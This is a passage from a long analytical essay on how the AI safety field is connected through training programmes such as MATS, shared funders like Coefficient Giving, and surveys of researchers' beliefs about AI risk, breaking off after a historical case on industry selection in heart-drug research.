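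Some streams are broad enough to mix several kinds of technical research. Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI have run one together, the "megastream". MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists its subjects, which include:

- AI control
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour
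- the internals of models

Mentors pitch projects to the fellows, who can also pitch their own, and MATS then matches people to projects. A fellow in this stream may hear about control and interpretability from people who work on them, but will have to learn about governance elsewhere.

Fellows meet people from other streams mostly outside their project work. MATS provides office space, housing, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Its seminars cover both technical safety and governance, and everyone presents at a symposium at the end. MATS employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with planning and obstacles. These managers see work across many streams and can tell a fellow when someone nearby has the same problem. They sometimes miss these connections, as in 2024, when new fellows were extending a former fellow's research without knowing that person. MATS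 regretted not introducing them earlier.

MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of applicants are accepted. MATS now arranges the funding, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. In 2024, fellows had to secure their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, which tied them more directly to a funder.

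The extension seems to bring subcommunities closer, at least for people who share an office. Of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension, about 45% signed up for desks at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research office, and 11% for desks at FAR.AI's office in Berkeley. The remaining 45% or so worked remotely. The London group heard talks by staff of Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact and visited Google DeepMind. One fellow, Sara Price, considered the extension the most valuable part of MATS, partly because its looser structure made it easier to collaborate with people in other streams. Remote fellows had much less of this contact with other groups.

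After that, fellows look for jobs, often at the places their mentors came from. In 2025 MATS said that more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other groups. All eight are also on the list of mentors' employers that MATS published for summer 2026 applicants. Both lists are advertisements featuring famous names, but they suggest that a group's staff train people whom the same group, or a very similar one, later hires. Thomas Larsen's move from MATS to MIRI fits this pattern. According to a copy of the MATS alumni page on Longterm Wiki, his mentor in winter 2023 was Nate Soares, who led MIRI.

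### What the alumni surveys show

MATS has published several reports on its alumni, which vary a good deal in quality. The 2024 survey, now mainly of historical interest, went to everyone from the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Only 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

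Successful alumni may have been more willing to reply. The true share working on alignment was between about 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, and about 90%, if all of them were.

The 2024 survey, still the best evidence on acquaintances, found that 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% had met a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. The median alumnus of summer 2023 had met six potential collaborators. MATS did not report how many of these contacts came from other streams, so the figures don't show whether fellows form ties across subcommunities.

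Among MATS alumni, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% who said so of mentorship. One respondent gained most from "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which raises the question of whether mentoring changes beliefs.

Three alumni reported in 2024 that they were working on making models more capable, two of them on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) at Anthropic, according to a correction from MATS. The published share of 1.4% counts only one of the three, because the other two answered too late to be included in the statistics.

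A smaller follow-up found less favorable results. About five months after the spring 2024 extension ended, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and three (17%) had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety.

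The next survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. In its analysis, again a working document, MATS uses 106 of them and warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to answer. A more serious problem is that the analysis's table, added up over all cohorts, puts 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and 86 at "frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models. The two groups can overlap, since a safety researcher at Anthropic could count as both, but the figure of 86 is very hard to believe.

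The results for cohorts 5.1 and 8.1 show why 81% is not a reliable figure for the share of MATS alumni who work at AI companies. Members of cohort 5.1, the spring 2024 extension, had a lot of trouble getting into AI companies, yet the table lists all four of its respondents as working at one. The 8.1 extension followed a summer programme that MATS had scheduled to end on 22 August 2025, so its fellows were at most a few weeks into the extension when the quarter ended, yet the table lists all 18 of them at frontier labs. Perhaps the software counted any answer to the question about employers as a yes.

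The survey's question about how MATS had helped looks sounder, because the answers are simple counts:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills got the most mentions of any single answer in the table, although connections and references together got 45. The text beneath the table nevertheless concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. The answers fit the idea that a fellowship both teaches methods and introduces people to each other, but they give no good reason to rank one above the other.

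According to the newest figures from MATS, on its page for the winter 2027 programme, 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. A year earlier, MATS gave a figure of 80% for those who had finished before 2025. The fall may only be because recent alumni have had less time to find work, or MATS may now be training people faster than the field can hire them. MATS does not explain how it decides which jobs count.

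These numbers don't show what the same people would have done without MATS. A programme that takes 6% of its applicants will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. A fairer test would compare the 126 people who got offers in summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list, whom mentors had also ranked, on where they work and whom they work with a few years later.

### Organisations that alumni founded

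MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team, more than 30 in all. Apollo Research is the best known. Timaeus and Simplex do basic research on neural networks. MATS also lists Atla AI, Leap Labs, Workshop Labs, Watertight AI and Theorem Labs, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct. A fellow from the spring 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research, and Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy. MATS now also lists Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million.

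Personal ties can become ties between organisations when people found a new group. The founders bring their methods and contacts, hire people they know, and may return to teach later fellows. For example, MATS helped to create Apollo Research, whose staff have since mentored MATS fellows.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has said that the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and MATS quotes this to applicants. As a founder, he is better placed to know how Apollo started than what would have happened without MATS. MATS has begun to support founders more deliberately through its new Residency, which takes up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months. One of the Residency's three tracks is for people who want to start a research agenda or an organisation.

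### Other ways into the field

Many people in AI safety never attended MATS, and some attended it after a shorter course elsewhere. The main alternatives differ in whom they train and how well the trainees get to know one another.

| Programme | Whom it trains | Where they tend to go | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Students and professionals, through online courses | Further training, government, AI companies | Coefficient Giving and other donors |
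| ARENA | Programmers who need machine-learning skills, in a bootcamp of a few weeks | Technical research jobs or another fellowship | Donors close to effective altruism |
| SPAR | Beginners who do part-time research online under a mentor | Often a full-time fellowship, including MATS | Philanthropic grants |
| LASR Labs | Technical people who write a paper in small teams in London | Technical safety groups and doctoral study | Philanthropic grants |
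| GovAI fellowship | Governance researchers, for three months in London or Washington | Think tanks, government, policy teams at AI companies | Coefficient Giving, among others |
| Horizon fellowship | People with technical knowledge who want to work on US policy | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | Good Ventures, among others |
| Anthropic's fellows programme | Engineers and researchers, with company staff as mentors | Anthropic and other technical groups | Anthropic |

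BlueDot has by far the widest reach. Coefficient Giving reported in October 2025 that BlueDot's courses had trained more than 4,500 people, including some who now work at the United Nations and the UK AI Security Institute. That is about seven times as many people as MATS has ever trained, but BlueDot's students take an online course, while MATS fellows spend three months with a mentor.

Governance researchers have their own training routes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 fellows in 2025. In summer 2026, at most 37 of the people with MATS offers had chosen one of the two tracks with governance or policy in the name. A think tank that hired from GovAI and Horizon and an interpretability group that hired from MATS and ARENA could therefore both consist almost entirely of former fellows and still have hardly any training ties to each other.

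Staff who move between programmes make up for a little of this. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says former members of its team relaunched the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and manage Anthropic's external partnerships in AI safety. According to MATS, one of its research managers was a baseball data analyst who changed career in 2025 after courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp.

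### The same funders pay for the training and the jobs

Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. For the winter 2027 cohort, the standard stipend and computing budget alone come to $43,200 per fellow, so 120 fellows would cost more than $5 million, not counting housing, travel or staff.

Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which made its first grant to the programme, for $250,000, in 2019. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) records another $2,321,550 for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. Kidd describes MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, disclosed in the 2025 letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager.

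Open Philanthropy also supports most of the alternatives for which grant records are easy to find. It recommended two grants totalling $2,995,207 to GovAI. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy, and $140,382 for ML4Good's bootcamps. The grants directory Grantable shows $11,837,990 from Good Ventures to the Horizon Institute in 2023, though a directory is weaker evidence than the foundation's own records. Transformer says that "a tight circle of EA-aligned donors" (those close to effective altruism) pays for MATS and ARENA.

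Shared-training and shared-funder ties therefore tend to connect the same groups. Someone might take a BlueDot course, get into MATS, spend the extension at LISA and then join Timaeus, forming a training tie at nearly every step. All four organizations have received money from Coefficient Giving. LISA received £563,600 in one grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, and Timaeus received $1,557,000.

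When groups share both a funder and a training program, the effects of the two ties are hard to tell apart in data. Suppose a survey found that staff of Redwood Research and Timaeus agreed with each other about some risk more than other researchers did. The two groups share a funder and both employ MATS alumni, so either tie, or neither, might explain the agreement.

Pairs of groups that share only training or only a funder would be more informative. MATS alumni at Anthropic trained alongside people at Timaeus, but their salaries do not come from grants. A university laboratory that relied on Coefficient Giving's grants and hired only its own doctoral students would share a funder with Timaeus but no training. If people at Timaeus agreed more with the Anthropic alumni than with the laboratory, shared funding would be a poor explanation for the agreement.

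### Hard cases

If one fellow in a MATS cohort studied the internals of neural networks and another studied export controls on chips, their later employers have a shared-training tie. The two fellows probably ate lunch in the same room and heard some of the same seminars, but they learned no common method, and neither one's mentor would know enough to write a reference for the other.

Most ties within a cohort are of this weak sort. A cohort of 120 people contains 7,140 pairs. If each stream had four fellows, only 180 of those pairs, about 2.5%, would have worked in the same stream. A count of ties should therefore separate people who shared a mentor or stream, people who shared only a cohort, and people who attended the same programme in different years. People in the last group may never have met, although many alumni stay in MATS's online chat, where they hear about jobs and possible collaborators.

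The definition of shared training can greatly change how common the tie looks. Suppose one group employs 20 people, five of them MATS alumni, and another employs ten, four of them alumni. Of the 200 possible pairs with one person from each group, 20, or 10%, consist of two alumni. If only two of those pairs were in the same cohort, and one of the two also had the same mentor, then 1% of all pairs shared a cohort and 0.5% shared a mentor. On a network map, the loosest definition would make the tie look twenty times as common as the strictest.

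A self-taught researcher whose only training was an online course is harder to classify. The definition includes courses, so this person has a tie to everyone else who took the same one. But BlueDot's 4,500 graduates alone would then form about ten million tied pairs, nearly all of them strangers. Their shared reading may influence what they believe, but they have no acquaintances or referees in common unless they met in a discussion group. It makes sense to record the course as common reading and to count a personal tie only between people who studied together. Someone who read the same material without enrolling has no training tie.

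Read literally, the definition leaves out mentors who work for AI companies. Suppose an Anthropic researcher mentors a MATS fellow who then joins METR. Because the mentor was never a MATS fellow, this would not count as a tie between Anthropic and METR. Yet the mentor taught the fellow directly, and most fellows have a weaker relationship than that with one another. It makes sense to count a mentor and their fellow as tied, along with any two fellows of the same mentor.

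Such a tie need not involve the company's money. MATS pays the fellow's stipend, largely from philanthropic grants, while the company contributes its employee's time and can assess a possible recruit. *Anthropic*, the MATS page for applicants to a stream with mentors from that company, lists Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI as common destinations for the stream's fellows. A fellow who goes to Redwood creates a training tie between Redwood and Anthropic, but not a common funder. In Anthropic's own programme, the company supplies both the mentor and the stipend, so fellows depend on it for both training and income until they leave.

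## Shared beliefs: what would count, and what has been found

Two groups can both believe that AI might kill everyone and still disagree about how likely that is, which research would help and whether anyone should keep building it. It helps to separate four levels of belief:

- Danger: whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe at all
- Odds and timing: how likely a catastrophe is, and how soon AI will be capable of causing one
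- Research: which work would do most to prevent it
- Policy: what governments and companies should do

People who agree on how dangerous AI is may still disagree on policy. Of two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, one may want to halt development, while the other thinks a halt is impossible and wants the most careful company to stay ahead. People with different fears can also support the same policy. Someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who fears racist chatbots can both call for independent tests before a model's release.

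Two public statements show how much agreement can differ from one level to another. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many people who want those companies to stop. An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign and that none did.

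Signatures are a rough measure of belief, though. One person who replied to Tegmark had signed the 2023 statement and liked the 2025 statement's safety condition, but didn't want public opinion to decide the matter. Another wanted global coordination but thought a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that MIRI's Nate Soares supported the 2025 statement even though he would have written a different one.

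### Danger

Nearly everyone in AI safety thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, and for many of them that is why they entered the field, so comparing them with other AI experts is more informative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In these statements, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The average ratings for six of the statements are below.

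| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
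| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On average, the safety researchers differ widely from the other experts on whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. They differ much less on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, a central step in many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous.

But the column for safety researchers represents very few people, probably seven, since every average in it is a whole number of sevenths. Only about 10% of the 1,090 experts Field contacted replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had attended the same fellowship, Cambridge's ERA:AI, where Field did the study. Their agreement may reflect their shared training as much as the views of the field.

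Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found serious worry outside the safety groups too. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. But they had invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 through recommendations and contacts from MATS, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously.

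Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants also said their colleagues tended to agree with them. A shared employer may therefore matter as much as a shared funder or fellowship.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on the stated concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom were not preoccupied with extinction. However, a researcher who doesn't list extinction as a concern may still think it possible.

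### Odds and timing

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports estimates from 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and these 59 agreed to share their answers.

Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the question. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another did not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed the future to AIs that kept many human values.

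The attendees agreed more about timing. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Asked when there would be a 50% chance of it, half of the attendees gave a year between 2031 and 2036, and the median was 2033. A commenter compared the results with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the middle half of the estimates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The 2023 question was about automating all work, and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, so differences between the respondents do not explain the whole gap.

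People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. Two attendees who both expected AGI in 2033 could disagree about the risk almost as much as any other two.

One critic of the survey argued that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they agreed with a single cluster of ideas, covering perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and had then given them memos promoting some of those ideas. The survey's author replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter listed five clusters that the summit might have missed, including MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaign group PauseAI. An attendee thought that roughly half of the five were decently represented. With more people from the missing clusters,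 the middle half of the answers would probably have spanned a wider range.

Neither this survey nor Field's reports results separately for interpretability researchers, evaluators and governance scholars. The figures show how much individuals' views differ, but not whether those views differ by subcommunity.

### Research and policy

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) gives a closer view of disagreements about what to do. For this FAR.AI project, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts how AI might cause a disaster, what could prevent it and what mistakes the field had made. The answers included:

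| View | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI could take over | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Governments should regulate AI development | 7 | 2 |
| AI development should go more slowly | 3 | 1 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a good idea | 1 | 3 |

Each number is a minimum, because not every subject came up in every interview. Seven people favoured regulation, for example, but the other ten were not necessarily against it or indifferent. The interviews are also fairly old, from March 2023 to February 2024. Nobody from MIRI took part, although many participants criticised it.

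People who feared the same thing still disagreed about research. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought interpretability was essential because researchers could reliably rule out deception only by looking inside a model. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted relatively more work on testing models from the outside. She thought such tests might provide up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability could provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that might not come in time.

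Shared vocabulary can hide differences in belief. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers use "alignment" for several ideals, including the avoidance of AI takeover and good social judgement in AI systems, and that these pull technical work in competing directions. Survey respondents who all support "alignment research" may therefore be supporting different projects.

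*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a high level of agreement among its contributors. But they set out to record points of agreement, so the document would show agreement even if they disagreed about much else. It also doesn't show how they would divide a budget among the priorities they can all accept.

When the summit's organisers asked about budgets, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to prevent people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by AI itself, and the rest leaned towards spending less. When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed a significant increase in resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Since the question was about additional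 resources, some who didn't choose technical research may value it highly but think it already gets enough.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers when an AI crosses them. Some thought any limit precise enough to enforce would miss the real danger, and others thought an early limit would block useful work. According to the paper's summary, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but according to its main text, only five clearly preferred these to fixed limits. At the summit, attendees broadly agreed in their memos that companies' voluntary commitments needed independent oversight. Transparency and outside checks may be the closest thing to a common policy, but they don't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence.

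### A single culture, judged by Haas's criteria

Despite these disagreements, some scholars see a single community. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in work that began at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They base this on four kinds of activity that spread its ideas and values:

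- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, chooses a career in AI safety and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. At each step the student meets people who treat the danger as a serious subject and learns what they count as a good argument, without a funder having to tell the student what to think.

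The FAR.AI interviews support part of this picture. Eight of the 17 experts called AI safety too insular, and four thought that too many people in it defer to a few leading thinkers. But nine complained that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, including those in Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so people can draw opposite conclusions from the same works.

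Ahmed and colleagues also use a looser definition than Haas does. Theirs requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, so a group could meet it and still disagree about what causes the danger and what governments should do. They studied the places where the community's ideas circulate most, so they could describe how beliefs spread but not how many people hold them.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied Haas's criteria to AI researchers and engineers in general and found strong shared causal beliefs, shared notions of validity and common policy projects. Those projects were fairly broad, such as putting more emphasis on ethics and safety. Today's AI safety subcommunities meet the criteria less well because they face more specific choices.

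These communities come closest to agreement on values. Theorists, interpretability researchers, evaluators, governance scholars and campaigners nearly all give great weight to preventing a catastrophe, though the summit's respondents disagreed about whether a future run by AIs with human values would count as one. The agreement weakens if AI safety is taken to include AI ethics, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat AI mainly as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it mainly as a problem of justice.

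The subcommunities share only some causal beliefs. Most accept that companies could build systems they cannot control, but they disagree about whether the most likely result is an AI takeover, a dictatorship or a slow loss of human influence. Their methods are weak evidence of these beliefs, since control researchers can plan for a hostile model while thinking one is unlikely.

The field as a whole does not share standards for what counts as valid evidence. If Hubinger is right that only interpretability can reliably rule out deception, a clean result from an evaluator's outside tests cannot reliably show that a model isn't deceptive. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Nearly all saw some value in research with human participants, but they disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence,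 and technical researchers tended to value such studies less than the others did.

A community could also share a standard of checking one another's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for such checks in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Alignment researchers seem to share a habit of admitting limitations, but not of checking one another's work. The sample was small and coded by one person, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

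The policy criterion is also not met, at least on the largest question. PauseAI campaigners want to stop the development that safety researchers at Anthropic are helping to carry out. Such strain can occur even within a single organisation. MIRI parted ways with its alignment theorists, the Agent Foundations team (MIRI, 2024). One reader of the announcement thought the theorists might find it easier to raise money from funders who dislike MIRI's politics.

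AI safety therefore looks more like several overlapping epistemic communities than a single one. The forum post *aog's shortform* describes two influential "scenes". People in the first, which includes MIRI, LessWrong and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI, think doom is likely and want to pause or stop AI development. The second, which includes Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, focuses on practical safety techniques. Each scene mixes several subcommunities but comes closer to meeting Haas's criteria than the whole field does.

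These verdicts may not last, because beliefs in AI safety change quickly. As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. According to *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), the political scientist Claire Dunlop has criticised Haas for not allowing for change in what a community shares. A group whose members all changed their minds together would be hard to classify.

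### Shared money and shared views

If common funding produced common beliefs by itself, groups with the same funder would agree and groups with different funders would not. There are documented cases of all four combinations:

| | Similar views | Opposed views |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funder | Cotra at Open Philanthropy and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, on outside testing | FAR.AI's Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Timaeus, on learning theory; MIRI and Anthropic, on halting AI development |
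| Separate funders | Geoffrey Hinton and grant-funded safety groups, on the danger | AI ethics researchers and supporters of the 2023 letters, on priorities |

In the FAR.AI interviews, Greenblatt agreed with Cotra that outside testing deserved more work relative to interpretability. Open Philanthropy paid Cotra's salary and supported Greenblatt's employer. Influence or selection could explain their agreement, but they could also have been persuaded by a good argument.

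In the same interviews, Garriga-Alonso, then a researcher at FAR.AI, doubted that parts of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, would help with safety. Timaeus bases its research on that theory. Coefficient Giving has funded both organisations, so it has paid for research based on the theory and for the salary of a researcher who doubted that parts of it would help with safety.

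MIRI and Anthropic disagree about something larger, since MIRI now wants the world to stop building the more powerful AI that Anthropic builds. Longterm Wiki reproduces the record of a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to MIRI to help programmers move into AI safety. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Moskovitz and Tuna were also major early investors in Anthropic. (Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.)

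The tie between them is weak, however, because the grant was small, it did not coincide with the investment, and an investor wants different things from a donor. This shows that money from one fortune can reach opponents, but it is a poor test of whether a large, continuing grant would change a group's position.

Open Philanthropy's own staff don't all think alike either. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking and had once run MIRI, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that "no single institutional view exists" there. He described his own view of superintelligence as close to Yudkowsky's and dated it to 2010, years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant.

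Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, endorsed the 2023 extinction statement after a career at the University of Toronto and Google. He did not need a safety grant to become worried, though he could have got some of his arguments from people who had one. Norbert Wiener is a clearer case because he warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people, decades before today's funders or forums existed, according to Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety*. Both cases show that people can come to believe in the danger without this money, but neither is much evidence about the more detailed beliefs on research and policy.

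A recent survey seems to belong with these cases. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the US national security experts who responded put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of AI leadership. They had made their careers in government and the military, not in AI safety. However, the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, so the survey itself is less separate from AI safety than its respondents are.

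AI ethics researchers are an example of the last combination. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes their anger at the 2023 letters, which they thought neglected the harm AI already does. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Roytburg and Miller use the name "distraction argument" for the related objection that attention to unlikely disasters takes talent and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. But they also cite broad support for a moratorium in 2023 as common ground between the two sides. The claim that the two fields have separate funders is more an assumption than a measurement.

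A pair can also belong in different columns depending on the question. MIRI and Anthropic belong under "similar views" on the danger of AI, since Anthropic's chief executive signed the 2023 statement, but not on a pause. Someone could therefore argue that AI safety is or isn't a single lobby by choosing which question to ask.

For the same reason, a few cases cannot show what causes agreement, only that each combination is possible. Suppose someone checked 100 pairs of groups with a shared funder and 100 pairs without, and found agreement on some policy in 70 of the first set and 40 of the second. Agreement would be much more common among pairs with a shared funder. If the numbers were 55 and 55, there would be no difference. Yet either result would put dozens of pairs in every cell of the table. Even the first result would not show whether the funding or the agreement came first.

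### If the main funder closed tomorrow

If Coefficient Giving shut down tomorrow, and Moskovitz and Tuna spent the money on something unrelated to AI, what would people in AI safety still agree on in five years?

Belief that AI is dangerous would almost certainly survive the loss of shared funding. MIRI held it before Open Philanthropy existed, Hinton reached it without a grant, and safety researchers at AI companies would still have their salaries. Fewer people might hear the arguments from professional campaigners or through fellowships, but the arguments now also appear in newspapers and parliamentary debates.

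Estimates of odds and timing would change a great deal, but mostly for reasons other than the loss of a funder. About a quarter of the summit's respondents gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, when the five years would end. By then they will have seen either something close to AGI or a clear delay, and either would probably change their estimates more than losing a funder would.

Opinions about research are harder to predict, because they depend on which researchers still have jobs. Companies would continue interpretability research, and the UK's AI Security Institute would probably keep working on control. Alignment theory and independent research would be more at risk. These losses could increase agreement without changing anyone's mind. If six of ten researchers favour one method and three of the other four leave the field, support for it rises from 60% to 86%.

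Other money would fill part of the gap. Coefficient Giving's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they advise dozens of other funders, some with billions to give. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its data look incomplete, since they include only about $1 million in interpretability grants, less than Timaeus alone has received.

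Experienced grantmakers might be harder to replace than money. A table by Manifund lists the equivalent of 70 full-time staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation. New funders with few staff might rely on the same advisers and references as earlier funders, which would preserve some of the agreement about which research is worth funding.

The communities have less agreement on policy to lose. Support for transparency and outside testing would probably last, because governments and companies have their own reasons to want them, and the disagreement over a pause would continue. Cooperation is more fragile. Groups that now share offices, attend the same meetings and sign the same letters might drift apart within a year or two of losing the grants that pay for these things, even if their members' survey answers stayed the same.

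A closure like this would also help separate the three explanations of the ties. If groups stopped cooperating but nobody's views changed, patronage would explain much of what now looks like unity. If current researchers kept their views but newcomers held different ones, that would suggest selection. If the same people changed their views after losing their grants, and researchers who never had such grants did not change theirs in the same way, influence would be more likely. A survey could start collecting data before any closure by asking the same people the same questions every year and recording who paid them, since smaller losses and changes of funding happen all the time.

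## Selection: how funding can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind

In the 1980s, drug companies helped make a disputed method standard in heart research without changing the opinions of the researchers they paid. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use this episode to explain how a funder can bias a field of honest researchers. If the same can happen in AI safety, groups that share a funder could come to agree even if no grant changed anyone's mind.

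### The heart-rhythm drugs

An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, sets off most heart attacks. In the 1970s the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing arrhythmias might prevent heart attacks. He warned, however, that the usual drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. The Harvard team gave the drugs only to patients at high risk and judged them by whether fewer patients died.

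Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth, were keener on the drugs and judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular. Heartbeat regularity was a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. It gave results in days or weeks, while a survival study took years and cost far more.

The companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. The companies also held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should assess the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths would cost too much, and another that Lown's system for grading patients' risk was unsuitable for research. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. The funded researchers published a great deal, and later wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. By 1986 researchers without industry money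 were using the quick measure too.

In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs greatly increased patients' odds of dying. By then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner think selection explains this better than corruption does. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after working with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Winkle, a cardiologist, was another early enthusiast with company funding. When he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

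Selection may not explain everything. Holman and Bruner accept that there were conflicts of interest, and a younger cardiologist who saw what happened to Winkle might have decided to avoid studying side effects. This is hard to rule out from the historical record, so they built a computer model in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement.

### Twenty researchers and two actions

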